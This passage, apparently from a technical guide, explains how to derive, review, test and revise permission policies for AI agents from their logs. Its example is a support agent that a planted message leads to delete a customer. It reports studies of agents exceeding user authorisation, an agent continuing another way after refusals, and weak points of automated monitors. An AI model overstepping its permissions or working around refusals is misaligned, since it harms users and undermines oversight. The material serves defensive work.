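Dividing runs into smaller groups, each with its own policy, reduces what an attacker can do in each run, but it also leaves less evidence for each policy. If the company writes a separate policy for its 400 billing runs, an action that never appears in them could still occur in about 0.75% of future billing runs.

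The same calculation works for a limit on an argument. None of the 240 logged refunds exceeded $80, so we can be 95% confident that less than about 1.2% of refunds would. At eight refunds a day, an $80 limit could refuse up to three legitimate refunds a month. The company may accept that, especially if a person can approve the larger ones.

All of these figures assume that the runs are independent and that future work resembles past work. Both assumptions can fail within a day at a support desk. If an outage causes 300 customers to send nearly the same complaint, the company may learn little more from those 300 runs than from one. The 3,000 runs also include only one month-end, so they are a very small sample of months.

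A company can partly correct for repetition by counting different kinds of request as well as runs. The two counts can be far apart. Sequeira and colleagues built the user prompts in Agent-Sentry's larger benchmark from 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings. They argue that rewordings add information because the agent may carry out each one slightly differently, but rewordings don't replace new tasks.

### Estimating what the log hasn't shown yet

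The company may also want to know how often the agent will use any permission that isn't yet in the log. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging what a sample has missed, divides the number of actions seen exactly once by the total number of calls. In the support agent's log, only report.export and customer.delete occur once:

2 / 7,742 ≈ 0.026%

To see why this works, suppose we remove one call from the log and check whether its permission still appears elsewhere. When we do this for each of the 7,742 calls, the permission is missing from the rest of the log only twice. That share, 2 in 7,742, estimates the chance that the next call will need a permission that isn't in the log.

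The agent makes about 258 calls a day, so a rate of 0.026% means one new permission roughly every 15 days. The estimate is rough because it depends on just two events, one of which was the attacker's deletion. Without that call, the estimated rate falls by half. The company should calculate the rate after removing flagged actions, or an attack will make the agent's normal work look more varied than it is.

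The estimate assumes that each call is an independent draw from a fixed mix of actions, but a retry depends on the call before it. If report.export had timed out and the agent had called it again in the same run, the log would contain two uses instead of one, and the estimate would fall by half even though the company had learned nothing new. Counting the runs that use each permission, instead of the calls, avoids this problem. Two permissions appeared in exactly one run each, which gives 2/3,000 new permissions per run, or again about one every 15 days.

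The result also depends on how detailed the rules are. Suppose the company wants to allow only the exact refund amounts in its log, and 12 of the 50 different amounts occurred once. The estimate would be 12/240, so the policy would refuse about one refund in 20 because its amount was new. The same 30 days can be enough for a rule about tools but far too short for a rule about exact arguments, because agents' arguments vary more between runs than their choice of tools does, as Yagubyan's experiment showed.

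Like the other two calculations, Good-Turing can't predict changes in the agent's work, such as December tasks that don't appear in a July log.

### When the data is scarce or unfamiliar

Sequeira and colleagues' tests show how much these assumptions can matter. The tests use two sets of recorded runs from the same seven agents. The larger set has 3,299 benign runs, between 237 and 681 for each agent. (The paper's text gives at least 5,000 for each agent, which contradicts its table of runs.) The smaller set, from the tasks of two existing benchmarks, has 126 benign runs.

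The table shows the share of benign runs that each of Agent-Sentry's two versions allowed, averaged over the seven agents. When the learning and test data came from the same set, the researchers tested on runs they had not used for learning.

| Learned from | Tested on | XGBoost | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set | Larger set | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Larger set | Smaller set | 64.4% | 79.1% |
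| Smaller set | Smaller set | 69.1% | 87.1% |

In the last row, the XGBoost version was also trained on a 10% slice of the larger set, because 126 benign runs were too few for it. Even so, it allowed only 4 of the shopping agent's 11 benign runs (36.4%), while the rule-based version allowed 8 (72.7%). The rule-based version needs only a few examples to find useful combinations because its detectors are fixed in advance.

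Both versions did worse on the smaller set when they learned only from the larger set than when their learning data included about 100 benign runs from the smaller set. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to how users wrote their requests. In the smaller set, a user might tell the agent to pay the bill in a file, so the agent had to find the account number there. Users in the larger set more often gave the account number themselves. A system that had learned from the larger set therefore treated many legitimate payments as suspicious. The smaller set also contained sequences of tools that were not in the larger set.

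Both versions still blocked over 90% of attacks on the smaller set, so the main problem with unfamiliar data was that the system refused legitimate work. A company would face the same problem if it learned rules from carefully worded test requests and then gave the agent to customers who write vaguely.

More data of the same kind made little difference. When the researchers raised the share of the smaller set used for learning from half to four-fifths, the benign runs allowed by the XGBoost version fell from 70.6% to 69.1%, while those allowed by the rule-based version rose from 84.9% to 87.1%. With so few runs per agent, differences of this size could easily be chance.

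When Sequeira and colleagues let the rule-based version learn from every run in the larger set, including the test runs, it allowed 99.8% of benign runs instead of 89.3%. A company can't do this, because it can't log future requests, but the gap suggests that most of the wrongful refusals came from work the rules hadn't covered. The researchers expect new kinds of legitimate work to keep appearing and recommend updating the system periodically.

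### When to start counting again

All three calculations assume that future runs will resemble past ones. That may no longer hold if the company replaces the agent's model. The new model might read a customer's record before every reply, or use a single broad tool where the old model used two narrow ones.

The same application can behave very differently after a change of model. When Abaev and colleagues ran their evaluation with GPT-4.1, six of the 80 ordinary runs failed because the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. When they repeated it with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, 37 did. Both models are now old, and the comparison measures the models' errors, so it doesn't show how long to observe a new one.

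Ben Naim recommends a new observation period after any of four changes:

- **Model:** A new version can choose different tools and arguments for the same request.
- **Prompt:** New standing instructions can change which tools the agent calls. The team that runs the platform often can't see such a change, because it happens in a separate code repository.
- **Tools:** A new tool, or a new option in an old one, gives the agent actions that the earlier log could not contain. It can also replace an existing tool and leave that tool's permission unused.
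- **Permissions:** An agent with wider access can do things that its old policy refused.

Each log entry should therefore include the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Without them, the company may count 1,500 runs of the old agent and 1,500 of the new one as 3,000 runs of the same agent.

A company that updates its model every two months will never have 90 days of data from one version. Its old log is still useful because the business's needs don't change with the model. For example, instead of waiting for the end of the month, the company can have the new version produce a month-end report in a test environment and record the permissions it uses. It can also replay a varied sample of old tickets. These tests rebuild much of the evidence in a few days, but they can't reveal new kinds of request.

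### A possible stopping rule

While the team waits, the agent keeps permissions it doesn't need. Sanders and Yue point out that the risk from an unnecessary permission grows the longer it exists. If staff already know that the support agent should never delete customers, they can remove that permission on the first day.

For the other permissions, a company could combine the calculations above with Ben Naim's idea of counting new behaviour. The following rule is a synthesis that nobody has tested, and its numbers are only starting points. The company stops observing when one version of the agent meets all three conditions:

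1. **Runs:** Each group has at least 3/*r* runs, where *r* is the highest rate at which the company would tolerate missing a given action. A tolerance of 1% requires 300 runs, and 0.1% requires 3,000.
2. **Calendar:** The period includes every task that the company schedules monthly or more often. Staff list the quarterly, yearly and emergency tasks and test each one separately.
3. **New actions per week:** Three weeks pass without a new action, apart from scheduled tasks and flagged events. If new actions appeared at random once a week on average, three quiet weeks would occur only 5% of the time.

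What counts as a new action should depend on what the rule restricts. For a rule about tools, it is the first use of a permission, and for a refund limit, it is a refund larger than any before it. The company can then finish observing the agent's tool use while it continues to collect refund amounts.

The support agent's 400 billing runs meet the first condition at a tolerance of 1%. Its 30 days of logs include a month-end, but staff would still have to list and test the rarer tasks. The third condition requires all the ordinary permissions to have appeared in the first nine days. They probably did, because the rarest of them occurs about eight times a day.

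The month-end report can't meet the first condition if the company treats it as its own group, because 300 runs would take 25 years at one run a month. Someone who knows what the report requires has to write its rule, using the single logged run as an example.

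## What the human reviewer sees and decides

After the software drafts its rules, a person decides which ones become policy. That person won't read 3,000 runs, so the proposal has to present the evidence in a form they can check.

### What a proposal should contain

A useful proposal sets each new rule beside the current one and gives the number of runs behind it. It lists the logged calls that the rule would have refused and any flagged events, with the reason for each flag. It also describes what the rule would allow that the agent has never done. The software's first draft for the support agent might look like this, with the two flagged actions left out of the evidence:

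| Permission | Proposed change | Runs behind the rule | Logged calls refused | Allowed but never observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ticket.read | None | 3,000 | 0 | Opening tickets unrelated to the request |
| customer.read | None | 2,400 | 0 | Opening records of unrelated customers |
| ticket.reply | None | 2,100 | 0 | A reply with any text at all |
| refund.create | At most $80, and only to the customer who opened the ticket | 240 | 0 | 30 whole-dollar amounts below $80 |
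| report.export | Remove | 0, plus 1 flagged | 1 | Nothing |
| customer.delete | Remove | 0, plus 1 flagged | 1 | Nothing |
| The other 34 | Remove | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The software fills in the fourth column by replaying the log against the new rules. The rules would refuse two calls, both already flagged. Dana's manager confirms that the report is due every month, so the reviewer keeps report.export for runs that produce that report. The reviewer rejects customer.delete because its only use came from the planted message. The final policy has five permissions and would have refused one of the 7,742 logged calls.

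A reviewer can easily overlook the last column because nothing in the log corresponds to it. The rule for ticket.reply is based on 2,100 runs, but it would also let the agent send one customer's address to another. The reviewer could accept that risk or ask for a separate check on replies. The reviewer could also raise the refund limit to $100 if the managers accept refunds of that size.

The reviewer won't open all 240 refunds, so the proposal could link to a few ordinary ones and to the largest. It should also give the dates of the observation period and the versions of the model, prompt and tools.

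### How Google Cloud presents a change

Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations* describes how its console displays a similar proposal. The console first lists the permissions an account has used, then marks how the recommendation would change the account's access:

- **Grey:** The account keeps the permission.
- **Red, with a minus sign:** The account loses the permission because it hasn't used it in the past 90 days.
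- **Blue, with a machine-learning icon:** The account hasn't used the permission but keeps it because a model predicts that it will.
- **Green, with a plus sign:** The account gains the permission. This occurs only for Google's own service agents.

The blue mark lets a reviewer distinguish predictions from recorded use. The grey mark is less informative because it apparently also covers unused permissions that come with a predefined role.

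In one of its examples, Google Cloud recommends removing a role with 708 permissions, none of them used in 90 days. A reviewer can't judge 708 permissions one at a time, but can probably say whether the account still has a reason to manage virtual machines.

A person with the right to change the policy applies or dismisses each recommendation, and the recommender never applies one itself. If the recommendation is for a custom role, the reviewer can edit the list of permissions first. The console records who acted and lets them undo the change for 90 days. On the command line, the reviewer marks the recommendation as claimed so that it can't change before they apply it. Human review is the default, but customers can also write a program that applies recommendations without a person.

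Google Cloud says its recommender never suggests a role that leaves out a permission used in the last 90 days. This protects working jobs, but the support agent's one deletion would count as use. The recommender would therefore keep customer.delete, and a reviewer would have to notice and remove it.

### Why widening needs a stricter gate

A widening is a policy change that allows something the old policy refused, and a narrowing only takes permissions away. If a mistaken narrowing breaks a task such as the month-end report, someone will complain and the company can restore the permission. But a mistaken widening may cause no complaint until an attacker uses it, and by then the customer's record may be gone.

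It therefore makes sense to require a person's approval for every change that widens permissions, and to give changes that narrow them a lighter check, such as a trial period and a notice to the team. Narrowing deserves more care when a refused call can do as much harm as a wrongly permitted one, as with an agent that freezes stolen payment cards.

A reviewer can't tell from a policy's length whether it has become stricter or looser. If someone deletes a rule that forbids refunds above $80, the policy gets shorter but allows more. A single edit can also loosen one limit and tighten another.

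### How Progent detects a widening

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that determines the direction of a change automatically. Progent writes a policy for each task, but its check would also work on rules mined from a log. Call the current policy *P* and the proposed one *P′*, and let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that *P* allows. The change is a narrowing, or no change at all, if:

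*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Otherwise it is a widening, even if it also removes some permissions.

There are too many possible calls to compare one by one, so Progent turns both policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, the kind of program that Restricter uses. For each tool, the solver in effect looks for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If it finds any, the change is a widening.

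Suppose the current rule allows refunds of up to $80 to any customer, and the proposed rule allows refunds of up to $100 but only to the customer who opened the ticket. The proposed rule is stricter about who can get a refund but looser about the amount. It would allow a $90 refund to the ticket's customer, which the current rule blocks, so the change needs approval. The proposal could show the reviewer that refund as an example, because it is easier to judge than two formulas.

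Progent automatically applies policy updates that narrow an agent's permissions and holds updates that widen them for approval. A company can send these requests to a person, accept or refuse them all, or automatically accept them for chosen tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. However, in their main experiments, Shi and colleagues automatically accepted every request to represent a user who makes risky decisions, so those experiments don't measure how well people would judge the requests.

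The check compares what two policies allow, not how much harm they could do, so an increase from $80 to $81 needs approval just as an increase to $5,000 does. The result also depends on the starting policy. Compared with the support agent's 40 permissions, a policy that keeps only the six it used is a narrowing, even though one of the six is customer.delete. A gate that required approval only for widenings would apply that policy without review. The first policy mined from a log therefore needs a full review. After the reviewer has removed customer.delete, any proposal to restore it will count as a widening.

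### Who should approve

The support manager knows what the agent's work requires, but refund limits also affect the company's money, and deletion permissions affect its customers' data. A change that loosens the rules on either should go to whoever is responsible for it. An employee in the middle of a ticket is a poor choice to approve a permanent change, because approving it is the quickest way to finish the ticket.

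Progent lets an organisation, an agent's developers and its users each write a layer of fixed rules, with priority in that order. A lower layer can't allow anything that a higher one forbids. The company could forbid deletions in the top layer and leave the refund limit to the support manager.

The agent must not be able to edit its own policy or approve changes to it. If it can write to its rules file, an attacker can use a planted message to get it to add customer.delete, and the system will then allow the deletion. Claude Code's auto mode has a default rule against an agent changing its own permission settings.

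*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends storing approvals, like the log, where the agent can't modify them. It also cites research in which a system carried out one approved action several times because the agent retried it or resumed after a crash. If Dana approves one $80 refund and the connection drops, a retry could send the customer a second $80. The stored approval should therefore include a count of its uses.

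### What a 93% approval rate means

All of this relies on people judging requests well. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users who accept 93% of permission prompts aren't necessarily careless, because most of the requests may be reasonable. Suppose 70 of 1,000 prompts ask for something the user doesn't want. A careful user refuses those 70 and accepts 93%. Another user refuses 70 prompts at random and also accepts 93%, but blocks only about five of the unwanted actions. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests each should have refused.

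### An experiment with known overreach

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment with 113 participants who lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

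One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
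|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least. The difference was statistically reliable against the first group, but not against the second after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time compared with approving each action.

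Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked those attempts without blocking any legitimate action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

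In the second group, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, and each one that ran did so because a participant approved it. Even so, people in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In each group, at least 84% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but may have welcomed. Participants had no real money or data at stake, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without them. The experiment can't show why that group approved more, partly because its members were prompted only about actions their own rules marked "ask".

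The result is a reason for companies that mine rules from logs to propose rules more specific than "ask before spending money". Yan suggests that software look for patterns in repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could propose allowing messages to that recipient while still asking about new recipients.

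### How software practitioners handle requests

Repeated approvals may not reflect a considered choice, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests.

| Survey answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
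| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check write, delete or privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are less likely to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |

One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure.

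The answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they read requests. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Still, the answers suggest that attention depends on the request. People who click through routine read requests may slow down for a deletion, and an average such as 93% would not show this difference.

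Yan's suggestion is compatible with this warning if the approvals only lead to a proposed rule and a person decides separately whether to accept it. The reviewer should consider the rule away from the task and be able to see the recipients and contents of the earlier messages, instead of getting another prompt with an "always allow" button.

Salerno and colleagues also found that practitioners care whether they can undo an action, and suggest that permission prompts show this. A policy proposal could show it too. A wrong rule about deletions does less harm if the company can restore deleted customer records from a backup.

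After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had set. The reviewer who rejects customer.delete should therefore check whether another permission could have the same effect, such as one that lets the agent overwrite every field in a customer's record.

### Changing a decision later

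*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and compares them with five commercial agents. It classifies each proposal by how users state their permissions, how the system turns those statements into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. Twelve proposals reduce the work of specifying permissions, for example by letting people write in ordinary language or by predicting the policy from the request.

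Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others adjusted the policy after users allowed or refused an action, but users could not prevent or reverse the adjustment. If a user hurriedly approved one customer deletion, such a system could turn that approval into a lasting rule.

The commercial agents were better at letting users revise permissions, but mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users couldn't inspect or fully control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the products' code, and they ran their tests in May and June 2026, so the details may have changed.

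### The case for automated review

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, and a company can measure its errors. Anthropic's auto mode allows file reads and edits within the project and sends other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

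The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model re-examines the same information and reasons through the decision. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

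| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let dangerous actions through more often. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

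The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It is not directly comparable with the rate for Yan's participants, who approved at least 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, because the two tests used different actions and different definitions of overreach. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement over running without any checks, but not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

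In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the classifier extended the user's approval of an earlier action to a similar one with different consequences.

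Software that mines approvals from a log could mistake approval of one action for permission to repeat it on other data. If Dana once approved the deletion of a duplicate customer record, she agreed to lose only that record. A proposal that cites past approvals should therefore give the number of separate decisions, who made them and which arguments they covered.

### One policy or thousands of calls

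Participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, approving the support agent's 7,742 monthly calls would take about 17 hours. A reviewer could spend a full working day on the policy in less than half that time. The reviewer could also choose a quiet moment to do it and consult the people responsible for refunds and customer data.

Someone who approves a single call knows the exact amount and customer, while the policy's reviewer has to anticipate cases that haven't happened. A mistake in the policy also applies to every run that follows. If Dana wrongly approves one deletion, the company loses one record, but a reviewer who leaves customer.delete in the policy lets every run next month delete a customer.

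A company can use both methods by applying the policy to routine calls and sending the exceptions to a person. The support agent could read tickets, send replies and issue refunds of up to $80 without asking. The system would refuse every deletion. Larger refunds would wait for Dana, who would probably see at most about three a month and have time to read each request properly.

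## Testing, enforcing and revising an approved rule

Before the approved policy replaces the support agent's 40 permissions, the company should test it on runs that weren't used to write it. The usual order is to replay the policy on past runs, run it in shadow mode, enforce it for a few runs and then for all of them.

### Replaying the policy on later runs

Replaying a policy means computing what it would have decided about each call taken from a log. The reviewer's proposal already included a replay, but it used the same 30 days of logs that the rules came from, so it gives little evidence of how the rules would handle new work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses how to schedule work among coding agents, recommends a temporal holdout, a later period that nobody uses while developing the policy. A later week is also safer than a random sample of old runs, because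 a random split can put near-identical complaints from one outage in both halves.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that replays the last 90 days of access attempts under both the current policy and the proposed one. It reports the attempts whose results differ, mainly as access revoked or access gained. Replaying the attempts under the current policy is necessary because the policy may have changed during the 90 days, and the report would otherwise mix the effects of those older changes with those of the proposal.

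This tool probably wouldn't work for the support agent. A simulation fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 access logs for the period, and the agent makes 7,742 calls in a month. The simulator also can't evaluate conditions, such as one that limits the agent to the customer who opened the ticket, so it reports the result as unknown.

Some logs lack the information a replay needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so replaying them could not test a rule such as "one refund per customer per week".

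### Seven refusals in 700 runs

Suppose the company keeps the week after the observation period for testing. The agent makes 700 runs that week, still with its 40 permissions, and the replay finds seven calls in seven runs that the new policy would have refused. (Refunds above $80 don't count, because the policy sends them to Dana.)

| Call | Runs | Cause | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
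| order.cancel, for duplicate orders after an outage | 3 | Missing permission | Proposes a rule for cancelling duplicates |
| refund.create, to an account holder whose colleague opened the ticket | 1 | Missing permission | Proposes including other people on the same account |
| refund.create, to customer C-280 instead of C-208 | 1 | Agent error | Keeps the rule, recovers the money and checks how the agent copies numbers |
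| report.export, when Dana asked only for a ticket count | 1 | Agent error | Keeps the rule and clarifies the tool's description |
| customer.delete, after a message with instructions | 1 | Suspected attack | Keeps the rule, restores the record and investigates |

To identify a missing permission, the reviewer asks whether the agent could have done the work without the call. The agent could have counted the tickets with ticket.read, so report.export was an error. Provenance helps separate errors from attacks. If "C-280" appeared in the customer's message, the wrong refund would also be a suspected attack.

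All seven calls went through because the old policy was still in force. The company now has damage to repair, but it can also see what the agent did after each call. It will lose that information once the system refuses such calls.

Four of the 700 runs (0.6%) would have lost legitimate work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.5%. The three cancellations also came from one outage, so they're closer to one piece of evidence than three. Once the company has used this week's runs to correct the policy, the corrected policy will need another independent test on different runs.

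The replay doesn't reveal improper calls that the new policy would allow, so someone also has to check a sample of the allowed calls, particularly refunds.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests the rule on live calls without refusing any of them. This can expose faults that a replay misses, such as a payment record that arrives too late for the rule to use.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an administrator can mark each policy ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. A LOG_ONLY policy never affects the decision, but the service counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. AWS calls this count the key signal for promoting a policy to ACTIVE, because a sustained zero means that the policy wouldn't block current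 traffic. For policies that score content, AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of real traffic before choosing a threshold.

A count of zero changed outcomes can mislead someone who is replacing a broad policy with a narrow one. The service allows a call if at least one active policy permits it and none forbids it. If the support agent's old policy still permits everything, a new LOG_ONLY policy that permits only refunds of up to $80 will never change an outcome. To see the limit's effect, the company would have to write it as a prohibition on refunds over $80. AWS also warns that some evaluations are incomplete and provides a separate count of them.

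*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow phase for a program that monitors an agent's output rather than its permissions. On its first production run, a check for repetitive text wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared, and it would have done so every day. The developers corrected the check the same day, and it raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed. The absence of alarms is evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a real fault.

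Shadow mode leaves the old permissions in place, so the company should enforce the ban on deletions immediately and test only the other rules in shadow mode.

### From a few runs to all of them

The company next enforces the policy for a small share of runs, often called a canary. Suppose it chooses ten of each day's 100 runs at random. If the corrected policy still refuses legitimate work in 0.5% of runs, such a refusal will occur in the canary only about once every 20 days. The canary is therefore a slow way to find missing permissions, but it is more useful for learning what the agent does after a refusal. Staff can learn this faster by submitting test tickets that should trigger refusals. The agent might report the problem to Dana, repeat the same call or, as one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found, continue another way.

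Each policy version needs a number, and each log entry should include the version used to decide the call. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway to several vendors' language models. The gateway distinguishes the saved version from the enforced one, so administrators can see when a change takes effect. If a running server fails to load a new version, it keeps the last good one. The gateway also adds every policy change to a log that accepts only new entries.

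In AWS's service, an administrator can return a faulty policy to LOG_ONLY without deleting it, and the change takes effect within seconds. But if the policy is a prohibition, this change widens access. Reverting to an earlier version can also widen access. If the only earlier version of the support agent's policy has 40 permissions, reverting to it would restore the customer.delete permission. The company should keep the ban on deletions in a separate policy and approve a safe fallback version in advance.

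Restoring an earlier policy doesn't undo what the agent did under the faulty one. Similarly, Shah and Kathrotia point out that removing a step of an agent's transcript from its prompt doesn't undo a file the agent wrote or a request it sent.

### How enforcement changes the evidence

Under the old policy, the log recorded the agent cancelling a duplicate order, replying to the customer and perhaps issuing a refund. After enforcement, it records a refused call to order.cancel and whatever the agent did instead. Software that reads this log can propose allowing order.cancel, but it can't determine which permissions the rest of the task would have needed, so the company may discover them one refusal at a time.

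The same problem limits replay. *READY or Not* (2026) explains that a company can run an agent once and replay the result under several policies if the policy's decision doesn't affect the run. This works for a rule about who checks the finished answer, but refusing a tool call during a run can affect what the agent does next, so replay of a rule that does this is reliable only up to the first refusal in each run.

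*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that enforcing a policy can also change the work that arrives later. If Dana learns that the agent can't cancel orders, she may stop asking it to. Refused attempts then stop appearing in the log, and the permission to cancel orders looks unnecessary.

A mistaken refusal can also lead to the removal of other permissions. If a rule stops the agent from opening some customers' records, the agent may never get as far as refunding those customers. The next analysis would find no refunds for them and might propose removing the permission to refund them too.

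The company can reduce these effects by keeping the log from before enforcement. It can also repeat refused requests in a test environment where the agent has the missing permission, and record how staff finish the work by hand. It should count runs instead of calls, so retries don't inflate the number of refusals.

### Policies that only grow

*TOMOYO Linux* (2026) describes a security layer for Linux that has similar stages. In learning mode, the system allows every request and adds any missing permission to the policy. In permissive mode, it still allows every request but leaves the policy unchanged, so the administrator can look for missing permissions. In enforcing mode, it rejects requests that the policy doesn't permit. A policy in learning mode can only grow, and the administrator has to judge when to end learning.

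If a company turns every approval into a lasting rule, it effectively never leaves learning mode. Suppose staff approve two exceptions a week and each has an independent 2% chance of being a mistake. After a year there are 104 exceptions, and the chance that at least one is a mistake is:

1 − 0.98^104 ≈ 88%

If each exception expires after 13 weeks and nobody renews it, at most 26 are in force at once, and the chance falls to about 41%. An exception for duplicate orders could expire sooner, once the company has dealt with the outage. A person should have to review how the agent used a permission before it is renewed. If use alone renewed the permission, an attacker could keep it active by using it.

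The company should also remove permissions that are no longer used. In *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer*, Scott, El Kanabi and colleagues describe how to repeat the analysis on a schedule. The system generates a new policy from the logs of a chosen number of recent days, adds hand-written lists of permissions to allow and deny, and stores the result in a repository that keeps earlier versions. If a permission is on both lists, the denial takes priority. For the support agent, the allow list could keep the permissions its yearly task needs, and the deny list could exclude customer.delete even if an attacker had used it recently. The system doesn't apply the new policy itself, and under the instructions an administrator should review it first.

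Every change that widens a rule needs a new review, even if it resembles one already approved. Five $20 increases that each look minor would together raise the refund limit from $80 to $180. Each proposal should therefore show both the new change and the total change since the last full review.

### Government guidance on reviewing permissions again

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the resulting document, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation evaluates the agent's permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's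 workflow, inherits the agent's permissions and uses them to change contracts and approve payments.

The agencies recommend two kinds of repeated check. One applies the current policy to every call. If a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision, so the agencies want a central service to verify identity and authorisation for each request. But a system can apply an outdated policy perfectly on every call, so people also have to review the policy itself. For this, the agencies recommend that organisations:

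- log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them regularly for drift and misconfiguration;
- arrange regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges;
- give priority to reviewing high-risk incidents, including those in which a guardrail triggers or a person denies an action;
- expand an agent's scope, or reduce its access, according to continuous evaluation.

The agencies don't say how often "regularly" means. They recommend granting permissions only for as long as the work needs them, and revoking extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, or delegate them without approval, unless the grant has an expiry timer and a record of who granted what.

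The guidance also advises organisations to start agents with little access and increase it in phases. Learning permissions from a log often starts with broad access, which the company narrows after observing the agent. A company can reconcile the two approaches by observing the agent in a test environment first, or by allowing only low-risk actions in production and adding others after review.

### How VEPA revises a policy

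People can make all these revisions by hand, but researchers have tried to automate them. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no rules and learns them from feedback on an agent's actions.

VEPA first uses a language model to convert each action into a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. A rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data to an external recipient. If no rule applies, the policy neither allows nor refuses the action, and another system, such as a language-model judge, can decide.

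After each batch of actions, VEPA receives feedback on some of its decisions and updates the policy in four steps:

1. **Propose:** A language model sees examples that the policy got wrong and examples that it got right. It suggests adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules.
2. **Verify:** An ordinary program checks that each rule is valid and that no possible action matches two rules with opposite decisions. If it finds a conflict, it returns an example to the model.
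3. **Replay:** The program tests the new policy on past failures and on past correct decisions. VEPA repeats the first three steps up to 30 times and keeps every valid candidate.
4. **Activate:** VEPA selects one candidate policy, but enforces only those of its rules that have enough supporting evidence.

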